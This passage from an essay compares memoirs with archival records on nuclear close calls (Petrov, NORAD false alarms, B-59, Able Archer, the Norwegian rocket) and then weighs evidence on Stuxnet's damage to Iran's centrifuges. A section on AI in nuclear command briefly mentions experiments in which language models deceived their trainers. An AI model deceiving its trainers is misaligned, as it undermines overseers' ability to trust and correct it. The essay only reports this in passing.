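Part of his evidence is the design of the warning system. The first radars supported the missile defences around Moscow. The satellites could see launches from American soil but not from submarines, and the radar network had gaps. A country that meant to launch on warning would have needed better coverage. The Soviet military seem to have accepted the gaps because they wanted to detect only an attack large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate. They also expected a period of tension before any nuclear war, which would give them hours or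 days to prepare their forces.

Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. His superiors could also have reasoned that they did not need to respond quickly, since nearly all of the Soviet arsenal would survive such a small attack. Popular accounts miss this second reason why the number of missiles matters.

Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button." In his account, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have responded to a convincing alarm from the warning system by issuing a preliminary command. This would have made it possible to transmit a launch order, but it was not a launch order itself. The order would have required evidence of actual explosions. A false alarm would not have produced any, so it would not have led to a launch, however many officers believed it.

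The Russian government has made a similar argument. When an association honoured Petrov at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's mission there said that no one could even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source, and that confirmation had to come from radars, satellites and intelligence reports together. Russia had an interest in making its forces look safe, so the statement adds little to what Podvig found.

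### Reasons to doubt him

Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, held the opposite view. In his account, the Soviets followed the United States into an "accident-prone policy of launch-on-warning". He thought the top leaders would have chosen to retaliate if their subordinates had told them an attack had begun and they had a couple of minutes to decide. He described the whole Soviet system in 1983 as nervous and geared to expect an attack.

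There was plenty to be nervous about. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Soviet agents abroad were collecting signs of a coming first strike, often inflated ones. (NATO's Able Archer exercise, which belongs with the next group of cases, was still some weeks away.)

On 1 September, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, radar operators tracking an American reconnaissance plane lost it and picked up the airliner. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but nobody on the ground took this as a reason to stop, and he was ordered to fire. The shootdown is the best evidence against relying on the higher commands to catch a mistake, since they had just failed to catch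 one. The comparison has limits, because shooting down one aircraft did not carry the same risk as starting a nuclear war.

Another objection, which the Brookings commentary suggests, is that a different officer might have taken the five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Five warheads could not destroy the Soviet arsenal, but they might destroy Moscow, and leaders who feared this would have had a personal reason not to wait for the explosion.

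Podvig's earlier work is also less confident. In 1994 he wrote that the warning satellites were vital for launch on warning, which he then called an important "building block" of both countries' deterrence (*The operational status of the Russian space-based early warning system*). In 2000 he and his co-authors described the Petrov incident as "all but disastrous", and wrote that it was unclear who had the authority to launch at the time. In 2002 he wrote that the Soviet plan of 1972 was for a system that could support launch on warning, but argued that in practice the builders had aimed for less. He seems to have changed his mind as he learned more about how the Soviets built the system. This counts in his favour, but it also shows that a specialist could interpret the same system in both ways.

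Leaders can also abandon a military plan. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), Podvig warned that leaders who had decided never to launch on warning could reverse that decision in minutes if they still had the technical means. He added that false warnings are the hardest accidents to recognise, because the officers handling one go through the same steps as in a real attack. He was writing about the United States and Russia after the Cold War, but frightened Soviet leaders in 1983 could have abandoned their plans too. However, his example was a report of a large-scale attack, while Petrov's computer showed five missiles.

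Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm. His account of what the Soviets planned is more convincing than Blair's, which has difficulty explaining the gaps in the warning system. But those gaps don't justify his certainty that nobody would have launched. It is reasonable to conclude that a different report by Petrov was unlikely to lead to war, but that the risk was still well above anything a government should accept. Some organisations already word the claim more carefully. Despite its title, NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says only that Petrov's decision "may have saved the world".

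### Which claims survive

If Podvig is right, the popular version loses its ending, but much of the rest remains.

| Claim | If Podvig is right |
|---|---|
| A warning system reported missiles that did not exist | True |
| Petrov correctly doubted his computer under great pressure | True |
| Petrov kept the warning from reaching Moscow | Probably false, because it went up the chain automatically |
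| If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the Soviet Union would have launched | False |
| The world was minutes from nuclear war that night | False |
| A false alarm could never start a nuclear war | Does not follow, because other governments may launch on warning |

The case for admiring Petrov does not depend on how much danger he averted, because he could not have known what the General Staff would do with his report and had to act as if it might matter. A bigger problem for that case is that he thought an attack was as likely as not, so by reporting a false alarm he claimed more certainty than he had. His choice was still sensible, because wrongly dismissing five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate, while wrongly confirming them might have led to a war over a false alarm.

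Podvig's version also has a different main safeguard, a policy of waiting for explosions, which would have worked even with a worse officer on duty. In the popular story, the only safeguard was the good judgement of an officer who happened to be covering for someone else. A government that believed the popular story might try to find more people like Petrov, while one that believed Podvig's would give its leaders more time to decide.

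### Petrov in arguments about AI

The Brookings commentary uses the case to defend a 2024 agreement in which Presidents Xi and Biden said that AI should never have the power to start a nuclear war. It argues that an AI trained on the Soviet doctrine of the time might have launched, because that doctrine "likely required immediate retaliation". The conclusion may be right, but this argument for it depends entirely on that reading of the doctrine, which Podvig disputes. If the Soviet plan was to wait for explosions, an AI that had learned the plan accurately would have waited.

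L'Osservatore Romano proposes the story as a "paradigm" for every discussion of AI in weapons. It says Petrov's superiors would have given the "green light" for a retaliatory strike as soon as he informed them. Its claim that one man's conscience prevented a catastrophe depends on this detail. Its wider argument, that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility for killing, would be just as strong without it.

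Vladimir Putin told the story on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai forum, an annual conference in Russia. *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова* (Mamrov, 2026) reports him saying that any algorithm would have treated the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike, whereas an experienced officer doubted it. This is difficult to reconcile with the 2006 statement from Russia's mission to the United Nations, which defended the country's nuclear forces by saying that a single warning could never lead to a launch. Putin wanted to show the value of human judgement, and he spoke as if one had nearly done so in 1983.

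Putin asked his audience to consider what a wrong choice would have led to and whether an AI could have reacted as Petrov did. In the usual counterfactual, Petrov himself confirms the alarm, but the second question replaces him with an algorithm. But an algorithm was already involved that night. The satellites' designers were proud that computers assessed the signals, and one of those computers classified the reflections as launches and raised the alarm. Replacing Petrov as well would have removed one human check and left the commands above him as they were. War would have become automatic only if someone had automated those commands too. Whether the case supports keeping a human in the loop today depends on how closely modern systems resemble the 1983 system.

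The AI Incident Database, which also lists the tank story, includes the alarm as Incident 27, "Nuclear False Alarm". The alarm certainly happened, so it belongs there more than the tank story does. Vox's *35 years ago today, one man saved us from world-ending nuclear war* (2018), one of the reports attached to the entry, says that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. It puts the initial deaths from such a war at between 136 and 288 million, based on a 1979 estimate of the effects of a full-scale exchange. To credit Petrov with saving that many lives, a reader must assume that all five steps would certainly have followed.

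People who worry about AI and other catastrophic risks have also made the anniversary a holiday. Petrov Day began with a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which urged readers to take a minute on 26 September to not destroy the world. Since 2014 some of those who observe it have held a small candlelit ceremony, in which the candles stand for steps in human history, from fire to computing. At two points, for Arkhipov and for Petrov, someone holds a flame close to a pile of papers that represents civilisation, and then takes it away. The script then covers AI, including recent experiments in which language models deceived their trainers. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, gave Petrov's family a prize of $50,000. The day has also spread beyond that circle. *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day* (2026), by the environmental writer Sam Matey-Coste, calls Petrov's heroism "more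 relevant than ever".

The script correctly has Petrov telling his superiors that the alarm was false, a detail many newspapers get wrong, and it says only that a different report could have set off a war. But it opens by telling participants that the story of humanity nearly ended in 1983, and the flame beside the paper conveys the same idea. A ceremony can make people feel the weight of such decisions, as the organisers intend, without settling what the General Staff would have done. Participants may leave believing that civilisation once depended on a single lieutenant colonel, which Petrov himself, as far as Podvig knows, never claimed.

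## Comparing memoirs with archives: other nuclear close calls

Most of what outsiders know about the Petrov incident comes from people who recalled it years later. For several other close calls, governments have released records made at the time, so readers can compare them with the memoirs. People who write memoirs merge events and make them more dramatic, while officials who write memos tend to play down their own failures. The released records have made some parts of the popular stories less alarming and other parts more so.

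### Which night did the phone ring?

Zbigniew Brzezinski was President Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who worked on his staff and later ran the CIA, described a false alarm Brzezinski received by phone in a 1996 memoir. William Burr quotes the passage in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In Gates's account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski told him to confirm it. Odom called back with a figure of 2,200, which meant an all-out attack. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he reckoned that everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he intended to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

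Gates blamed exercise tapes that someone had mistakenly loaded into the computer. That was the usual explanation for a false alarm at NORAD on 9 November 1979, and in 2012 Burr dated the call to that day.

The date is hard to reconcile with the records. The November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, when Brzezinski is unlikely to have been asleep. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained it to Carter in a top-secret memo, part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Brown wrote that officers noticed anomalies within a minute and judged the warning false in under six. They held a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency telephone call among senior commanders, but saw no need for a Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the president. Brzezinski's covering note is three sentences long and passes on Brown's conclusion that the system "has been vindicated".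 The short note proves little by itself. Brzezinski might have written more if he had just been a minute away from recommending nuclear retaliation, but he had already sent Carter another memo the week before.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits better. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) put its first indication at 2:26 a.m. in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Odom listened in on that night's conference and wrote, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie." Burr used the line as a headline for a second collection at the National Security Archive, published in 2020.

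The numbers also fit June better, though only loosely. A faulty chip that night was turning zeros into 2s in messages about incoming missiles, so the displays showed 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Boing Boing (2016), dates the call to 3 June and says Odom reported 220 missiles. Both 220 and Gates's 2,200 contain only 2s and zeros, as expected from such a fault, but Gates's figure of 250 does not. Neither Brown nor the senators give 2,200 for either alarm.

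| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | The call, according to Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in Washington | mid-morning | 2:26 a.m. | 3 a.m. |
| Missiles reported | about 1,400 | 2, then 200 | 250, then 2,200 |
| Cause | simulated attack from test software | faulty chip | exercise tapes |

In a 2013 interview, Brzezinski dated the call to 19 November 1979, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. Hart and Goldwater list four Threat Assessment Conferences for 1979 and 1980, but none took place on that date, so Brzezinski's memory does not settle when the call took place.

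He may have mixed in details from yet another night. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call because a West Coast radar had indicated that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski later that day how "chilling" it was to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski but didn't, because no second radar had confirmed the track. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

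Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association originally dated the call to 9 November 1979, in an essay that survives as Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). After Burr published the newer documents, Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) but kept the 2,200 missiles and the simulation software. The corrected version therefore combines the date of one alarm with the cause of the other.

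The call probably took place in June 1980, but neither the senators nor the White House fact sheet on the incident mentions it. The count of missiles and the one-minute margin depend on Brzezinski's memory. The margin is more doubtful than the count, because the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, and Odom was listening to their conference.

The date of the call also affects whether officials misled the press. In November 1979 they told reporters that the alert had been "insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials", according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). Burr thought this misleading when he believed that Brzezinski had received a call on the day of the alert. If the call came seven months later, the officials were probably telling the truth. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was alarmed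 by reports that nobody had told the president or the secretary of defense, and he complained to Carter. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, but he did not tell Brzezinski that Brezhnev had the facts wrong.

### The tape and the chip

Many writers still blame the November alarm on a training tape. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that a technician mistakenly inserted one into a NORAD computer. Burr calls the "wrong tape" account a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed from the test to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. When Senator Gary Hart asked why anyone was testing software on that computer, NORAD officers told him that they had requested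 a separate one and been refused for lack of funds. The documents therefore describe a weakness that NORAD knew about but could not get the money to fix, rather than one person's mistake.

The faulty chip of June 1980 is a similar case. It cost 46 cents, a price that newspapers emphasized. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to keep the lines open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so one bad component could make a test message look like a warning of an attack. NORAD also had no display showing what it was sending. The senators found that the Air Force had divided management of the warning system among four commands and bought its computers under the same rules as payroll machines. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that tests could not make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the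 sentence.

The same documents make the June alarm look less dangerous. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and the Pentagon's command centre received data on submarine missiles directly from satellites and radars as well as through NORAD. Officers could compare the two, and the sensors showed nothing. The reported attack also followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews did start their engines, and one airborne command post took off in the Pacific after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. The fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon gives much the same account of the night, although the cause was still unknown when it was written.

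Popular accounts tend to make the military response to the November alarm sound more like the response in June. Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces "went on full alert" in November, and Wright writes that bomber crews went to their planes. But Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without him aboard. Brown had reasons to sound reassuring, but he was writing in a secret memo that Carter could check, and he admitted there that the incident caused him "real concern".

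Archivists' summaries need checking too. According to one headline in Burr's 2020 collection, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the November warning that an attack was under way. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time NORAD took to be confident that *no* attack was under way. The second account fits Brown's memo far better, so the headline is probably missing the word "no".

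Further releases revealed more false alarms than the public had known about. One, on 28 May 1980, remained unknown until Burr published Brown's memos. After that alarm and two more in June, Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "to be very serious". The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) then published Odom's October memo and other records from the same years.

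### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) repeats a version in which three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire its nuclear torpedo, and one refused. The story became famous in October 2002 at a conference in Havana, where Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* added that an attack would almost certainly have led to annihilating retaliation.

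The main witness was Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board. Mozgovoi (2002) printed his recollections in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov describes the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordering his men to prepare the torpedo and shouting "We will die, but we will sink them all". Then Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath". He consulted Vasili Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

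Orlov describes no vote or veto in that passage. The furious captain talks to Arkhipov and Maslennikov and calms down, and Orlov gives Arkhipov no larger part than Maslennikov. The story that Arkhipov alone refused may be true, but it needs another source.

Arkhipov had given his own account five years earlier, at a Moscow conference, and had died by the time Orlov's appeared. In the talk, which Svetlana Savranskaya translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997), he placed the danger at a different moment. He said the submarine was already on the surface when American planes flew over it, and one "turned on powerful searchlights and blinded the people on the bridge". According to a press report reproduced by the National Security Archive, Arkhipov argued that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine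 was under water, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been firing at it or only around it.

In his talk, Arkhipov played down his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing, as an officer speaking publicly about a dead comrade might well do. The National Security Archive says the talk "implicitly confirms" that the captain could have used the torpedo. This is a fair reading, but still an inference from Arkhipov's hints.

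Savranskaya, who directs the Archive's Russian programmes, also interviewed Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine in the group. In Ketov's version, Savitsky believed that war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get below at once because a signalman with a searchlight was stuck in the narrow hatch. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, realised that the Americans were signalling and called him back. This is the most frightening version because so much depends on a blocked hatch. But Ketov was not on Savitsky's submarine, so he must have heard the story from someone else.

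The witnesses disagree about whether the crisis came before or after B-59 surfaced, and about whether Savitsky gave an order or only lost his temper. They may be describing two moments of the same night. The captains Savranskaya interviewed also remembered their instructions differently. Some thought that only Moscow could authorise firing the torpedo, while others recalled an admiral telling them to use it if an attack breached the hull. The National Security Archive, which did much to publicise the story, calls Orlov's account of the torpedo order "controversial".

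The presence of the torpedo is not in dispute. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, write that the US Navy did not know the submarines it was hunting carried nuclear weapons. On 31 October it forced another submarine to the surface, and it too was carrying a nuclear torpedo. Historians who studied the crisis before these disclosures left out one of its main dangers.

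If Orlov or Ketov is right, a nuclear explosion was nearer in Arkhipov's case in 1962 than in Petrov's in 1983. Petrov's alarm had to pass through several headquarters and the Soviet leadership before anyone could launch a missile. The men who could fire B-59's weapon were aboard the submarine with it, probably out of contact with Moscow. Whether Kennedy would have answered a nuclear explosion at sea with an all-out attack is a separate question, and nobody knows enough to say that he "almost certainly" would have.

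### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The evidence about how dangerous it was has shifted more than once. American intelligence at first played down the danger. In January 1989 Leonard Perroots, the general whose restraint the Brookings commentary praises, questioned that judgement in a memo as he was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The memo led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

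The board finished its review in 1990, and the Archive obtained it in 2015 after a twelve-year fight. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports its main finding that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board concluded that Soviet leaders really believed the United States was seeking enough superiority to strike first. It also judged that the American officers who did nothing about the Soviet alert had acted correctly, but from instinct rather than informed guidance. This makes Perroots a weaker model of conduct, because he made a good decision without understanding how frightened the other side might be.

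Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, disputed the whole story in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using intelligence files from the archives of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies. Popular accounts hold that Project RYaN, a Soviet effort to collect signs of a coming nuclear attack, fed the panic during Able Archer. Miles found that the project was nowhere near operational at the time, and that Warsaw Pact observers had watched the exercise calmly. If they had thought a nuclear strike would come within days, he would have expected to find some trace of it in the files.

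A few months later, the US government released records that supported the other side. Jones and Hoffman, in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, reported that the Soviet Union had loaded fighter-bombers in East Germany with nuclear bombs and put them on 24-hour alert. The alert included "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". People already knew that the exercise had worried the Kremlin, but not exactly how Soviet forces had responded. For anyone who had accepted Miles's argument, this correction made the incident look worse.

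It doesn't refute him completely. Commanders may have loaded bombs onto aircraft because they feared an imminent attack, or because they thought one unlikely but didn't want to be caught on the ground. Miles's evidence, in turn, could understate Soviet fear. Allied files show what Moscow told its allies and what their own officers saw, but the Soviet leadership could have been more worried than it let them know. The Politburo and General Staff records that would decide the question remain largely closed.

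Both sides could accept that some Soviet forces took unusual and dangerous precautions. They disagree about what the leaders in Moscow believed. Even if the leaders were afraid, they may not have come close to ordering a strike, and nobody has produced a document showing that they considered one. Not all the American records are open either. In 2022 a federal judge let the CIA keep withholding Perroots's memo, although its text was already public.

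### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be the start of an American attack. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. In the popular version, President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase and had minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

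There are hardly any archives to check this story against. The central claim comes from Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Kimball writes only that Yeltsin "reported" activating the system, but Sweeney goes further and says Russia was on "high alert". Yeltsin's army was then fighting a badly run and unpopular war in Chechnya, which gave him a reason to exaggerate so that he looked like a leader in firm control of a powerful state, though this doesn't prove that he did.

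Even if his statement was accurate, Yeltsin could have activated the briefcase without considering a launch. The briefcase is a communications device that lets the president confer with his commanders and, if he decides to, send an order. In Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, a preliminary command came well before any launch order, so Yeltsin may still have been far from a decision. Officers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. No public record shows that anyone advised him to fire, or what he would have done if the rocket had stayed on the screens longer.

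The alarm still gives people one reason to worry about such incidents, because it came when relations between Moscow and Washington were good and after a notification that should have prevented it. The good relations did make the warning easier to dismiss.

### How close were they?

Experts who have compared these cases mostly agree on what happened but disagree about what it means. The American figures for 1979 and the first half of 1980 illustrate why. Officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four cases escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference. None reached a Missile Attack Conference, and Hart and Goldwater noted in 1980 that nobody had ever convened one.

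Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, would see these numbers as evidence that the safeguards were working. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), he reviewed about three dozen alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945 and concluded that most accounts overstate the danger. He argues that the world has avoided nuclear war through prudence and sound procedures, and that luck is a poor explanation for such a long run of good outcomes. Brown similarly told Carter that, in the November alarm, the system had corrected its errors before they could cascade.

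The political scientist Scott Sagan draws the opposite lesson in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used the American nuclear forces to test two theories about organisations. According to the first, good training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can make even hazardous operations reliable. According to the second, serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems whose parts interact quickly and in ways nobody can fully foresee. Sagan had expected nuclear forces to be a favourable case for the first theory, but he found far more near misses than it predicted. He also found that backup systems could themselves cause accidents, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the way they had designed the system.

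Sagan argues that the sensors contradicted the false data in 1979 and 1980 because nothing else happened to be going on at the time. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of the alarms, officers might have seen what looked like confirmation. This was plausible, since on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet submarine missiles launched in a training exercise led to one of the four Threat Assessment Conferences. A defender of the system can answer that a few test missiles would not have matched a display of hundreds, and that officers had several other reasons to doubt the display. It is therefore better to ask how independent the safeguards were of one another than how many there were.

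An alarm can also be dangerous even when the side that receives it never believes it. In June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials what would happen if Soviet officers saw American bombers preparing for take-off and raised their own alert in response. According to Burr's National Security Archive collection, one official could only hope that the Soviets "have as secure a system as we do". Brown's argument that American officers would catch American errors did not address how the Soviets might respond.

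Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) examined 13 cases and mostly supported Sagan's view, since it credited individuals more than procedures. Benoît Pelopidas, one of its four authors, has since developed the argument about luck, objecting to treating a good outcome as proof that somebody was in control. If Ketov's story is true, a signalman in a hatch gave Arkhipov the seconds he needed, and no procedure had put the signalman there. Because Pelopidas co-wrote the report, its verdict and his later articles are not independent assessments.

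Tertrais and Pelopidas could agree on every fact about B-59 and still disagree about the risk. In Tertrais's view, the Soviet navy had put an experienced officer on board, so Arkhipov's good sense was part of the safeguard. Pelopidas would ask what would have happened on a submarine without him, such as the three others in the group. One of these, which surfaced on 31 October, also carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew did not fire it. This is some evidence for Tertrais's view, although nobody has shown that that submarine's captain came under the same strain as Savitsky.

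All of them rely on people to catch the machines' mistakes, and so did the senators, who warned that false alerts "will occur" again. But the senators noted an "air of confusion" on 3 June after officers had decided the data were false. They asked whether those officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. If commanders learn from each false alarm to distrust their screens, they become less likely to start a war by mistake but more likely to miss a real attack.

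## Measuring the effect: Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuges

Anyone with the right skills can still examine the Stuxnet worm. Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, announced its discovery on a security forum in July 2010. By early 2011 the security firms Symantec and ESET and the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner had all published analyses of the code, and they could check one another's work against it. Nobody has produced the doctored software in the Siberian pipeline story, so researchers can't examine it the same way.

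People who cite Stuxnet often claim that it reached the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, broke about 1,000 centrifuges there and set the nuclear program back by years. They usually add that the United States and Israel made it. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others, and the doubts concern Stuxnet's effects.

### From the code to Natanz

A uranium centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium atoms, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier ones. Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges at Natanz that used an old and fragile design called the IR-1.

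The code was evidently written for such machines. It interfered with equipment that controls the speed of motors, and contained a setting that matched the IR-1's normal speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, could check this match against an interview that their organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, had held with a government official in mid-2008. The official had given the same speed two years before the worm came to light, so he could not have been fitting it to the code.

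Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of equipment that Stuxnet's code searched for. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited the plant, but Iran had never told the agency which makes were used there. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about the plant's equipment than the IAEA inspectors did.

Other evidence points to Iran. *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) reported that more than half of some 60,000 infected computers were in Iran. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", but claimed that Iran had caught it in time. Within days President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that enemies had "succeeded in creating problems for a limited number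 of our centrifuges".

Ahmadinejad's admission is good evidence because it embarrassed his own government. But he blamed software installed in "electronic parts", and he did not name Stuxnet or Natanz in the quoted sentence. Farwell and Rohozinski nevertheless write that he admitted Stuxnet had set the program back. His words could also describe an older kind of sabotage. The *New York Times* had reported that a foreign intelligence service tampered with power units Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges. Still, the design of the code, the pattern of infections and the Iranian statements are consistent enough to make it close to certain that Stuxnet reached Natanz.

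### Counting the broken machines

The best evidence about damage comes from the IAEA, which reported every few months how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how many were working. Iran ran them in linked groups of 164, called cascades, and 18 cascades made up a module. The first module worked fairly well throughout. The second had serious trouble, as the inspectors' counts of its cascades show:

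| Date | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected or out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between November and the end of January, Iran disconnected 11 cascades, which held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines, and inferred that the old ones had broken. In a *Wired* article, the journalist Kim Zetter (2011) reported that inspectors reviewing footage from cameras outside the cascade rooms were stunned by the rate of replacement, and that later estimates put the total at between 1,000 and 2,000 over a few months. The inspectors could not determine why the machines had failed, because their job was to track nuclear material and they had no right to ask.

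The IR-1 often broke without any sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% could fail in a year, and those normal failures have to come off the total:

excess breakage = machines replaced − (annual failure rate × machines installed × years)

Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. If Iran replaced 1,000 of them over three months, that was about 780 more than expected at a normal replacement rate of 10% a year. The excess falls to about 570 if the replacements took six months, and to about 130 if they took a full year. The inspectors' counts support the shorter periods. The excess may have been somewhat larger, because 10% was the top of the normal range and many of the installed machines were not yet spinning.

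The normal failure rate may be unreliable. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, published three years after Stuxnet's discovery, describes an earlier version that someone submitted to an online virus-scanning service in 2007. Nobody recognised it at the time. Langner thinks its purpose was to make centrifuges wear out early. If it was already damaging centrifuges at Natanz before 2009, some of the failures that officials regarded as normal were sabotage, and subtracting them understates the damage. Langner does not know whether that version had any effect.

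Albright and colleagues also considered whether a bad batch of parts had caused the failures in the second module. They thought this possible but odd, since Iran would have had to build its second module worse than its first, and the faulty machines would have had to run for a long time before failing together. They called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" and said that questions remained. Langner likewise writes that any problems recorded in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had another cause.

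The sudden loss of so many machines, together with Ahmadinejad's admission, makes it very probable that Stuxnet broke centrifuges. The number is much less certain, but the counts support an estimate of several hundred, and possibly more than a thousand.

Later accounts state the popular figure with more certainty than Albright and colleagues did. They labelled their report a preliminary assessment and posed the figure of 1,000 centrifuges as a question in its title. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, cites them for an estimate of "over a thousand" destroyed, but lists 1,000 in a table without qualification. *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) also states that the worm destroyed over 1,000 centrifuges, without calling the number an estimate.

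Many writers add that the damaged centrifuges were a fifth of the plant's total. An article from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, describes about 980 damaged centrifuges as one-fifth of the total at Natanz. Six cascades contain 984 machines, which is about 11% of the 8,692 installed. They were roughly a fifth of the machines enriching uranium in August 2009, which were in 28 cascades, so writers who repeat the fraction should say that it refers to working machines.

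### From years to months

In an early estimate quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, the security firm Kaspersky Lab suggested that Stuxnet may have set back Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon by "five years or more". According to the Cato Institute, other early estimates ranged from three to five years, but later assessments put the delay at months. Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) puts it at less than three months. Langner is an exception among later analysts, estimating two years.

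| Source | Estimated delay | What it delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab | five years or more | progress towards a weapon |
| Early estimates reported by the Cato Institute | three to five years | the nuclear program |
| Langner | two years | the nuclear program |
| Later assessments reported by the Cato Institute | months | the nuclear program |
| Slayton | fewer than three months | the nuclear program |

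Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Iran could lose a thousand centrifuges and have to postpone expanding the plant without producing any less uranium. A draft report by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), said that the worm had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, which Iran could enrich further for a bomb.

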